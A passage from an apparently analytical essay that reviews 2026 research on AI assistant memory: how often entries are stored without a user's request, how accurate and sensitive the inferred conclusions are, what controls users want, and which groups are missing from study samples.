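People can endorse or reject a record only if they see it, and assistants store most of what they remember without users asking them to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers and found that only 4% followed a message containing a request such as "remember this". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) put the share at 4.64% of 7,051 updates and contrasted this with OpenAI's assurance to users that they are "in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

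Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. That is a good result for a system that writes its own notes, but about one entry in six was not. They also found psychological content, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, in 52% of the entries. Maria might need longer to decide whether she is afraid of failing her father than to spot a wrong address.

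Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that draws conclusions about people from their ChatGPT histories, and tested it with 18 regular users. Each person assessed about 12 conclusions, half of which had caught their eye and half of which were the most sensitive of the rest. Participants rated 77% of the 215 conclusions as accurate and were more curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion.

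Some of the discomfort came from mistakes. One person had pasted in a job advert, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another had asked for something once, and the tool described it as a habit. In other cases the conclusion was right but unwelcome. Participants thought 23 of the 166 accurate conclusions weren't useful for the system to know. One was a detail about gender identity in legal records, which the participant called "a little bit of a violation".

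Users need more than a single "Is this right?" button, because participants wanted to correct the wrong conclusions and to restrict who could use some of the right ones. They were fairly comfortable with the AI company using the conclusions (3.75 out of 5), but much less so with advertisers (2.58) or outside tools that act for the user (2.34).

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends that a memory page separate what users said from what the system concluded, and let users mark events as over. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a participant wanted to block certain memories for a while without deleting them. Maria might use that for the weeks after the stroke.

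Each of these controls gives the user more work. *What should AI forget?* (2026) points out that users often misunderstand what deletion does, and that they have to repair the record one memory at a time. An assistant could reduce this work by showing the user the few entries that affect a decision it is about to make. Before it books a cheaper care agency, for example, it could show Maria the entry "money is tight" and ask whether that is still true.

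### Who is missing from the evidence

Most of the people in these studies were adults who signed up online and were comfortable reading long texts on a screen. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were 18 to 54 years old and fluent in English, and most used ChatGPT every day. Of the 80 people whose memories Dash and colleagues studied, two were 65 or older. Kirk and colleagues say that even PRISM, with participants from 75 countries, skews towards White, Western and English-speaking people.

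The gaps matter because groups can judge the same replies differently. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings in English and German from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Participants aged 51 to 60 rated replies 40.6% less helpful than the youngest group did, and men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. All the prompts touched on gender and the replies came from a model without safety training, so the figures may not apply to everyday help. But a reward model trained mostly on ratings from people in their twenties could well mispredict what Maria's generation finds helpful.

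Covering more countries doesn't help much if there are only a few people from each. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 112 people in seven countries about which values AI systems should follow in four settings, including healthcare and education. That is four people per country and setting. The models tested matched the answers from India least well, but 16 people are too few to represent India. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may not capture the world's diversity.

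Evidence about disabled users is also thin. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports interviews about disclosing a disability to AI systems. Five participants wanted a visible record of what the assistant stores. One of them thought that controls over what carries across conversations would "probably be overwhelming", but still wanted to make the assistant forget certain health symptoms. A participant outside this group said more control would help only "if AI were not so ableist". A detailed memory page that suits a daily user of ChatGPT could be another chore for someone who is ill or tired.

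Children and people with low literacy appear even less often in this research. Someone who reads slowly may accept a summary just to move on, which would make endorsement an even weaker test of understanding. It might work to read the record aloud to them, or to act out two ways the assistant might behave and ask which is better, but researchers would have to test this.

The four tests also leave out Maria's father, although the value on her card is his independence. Maria answers all the questions because she is the user. She could give stable answers, recognise herself in the record and approve of everything the assistant does, even if her father dislikes the alarm on his pill box and has never told her. To find out whether the assistant has understood his independence, someone would have to ask him, probably in a few short spoken questions if the stroke has made reading difficult.
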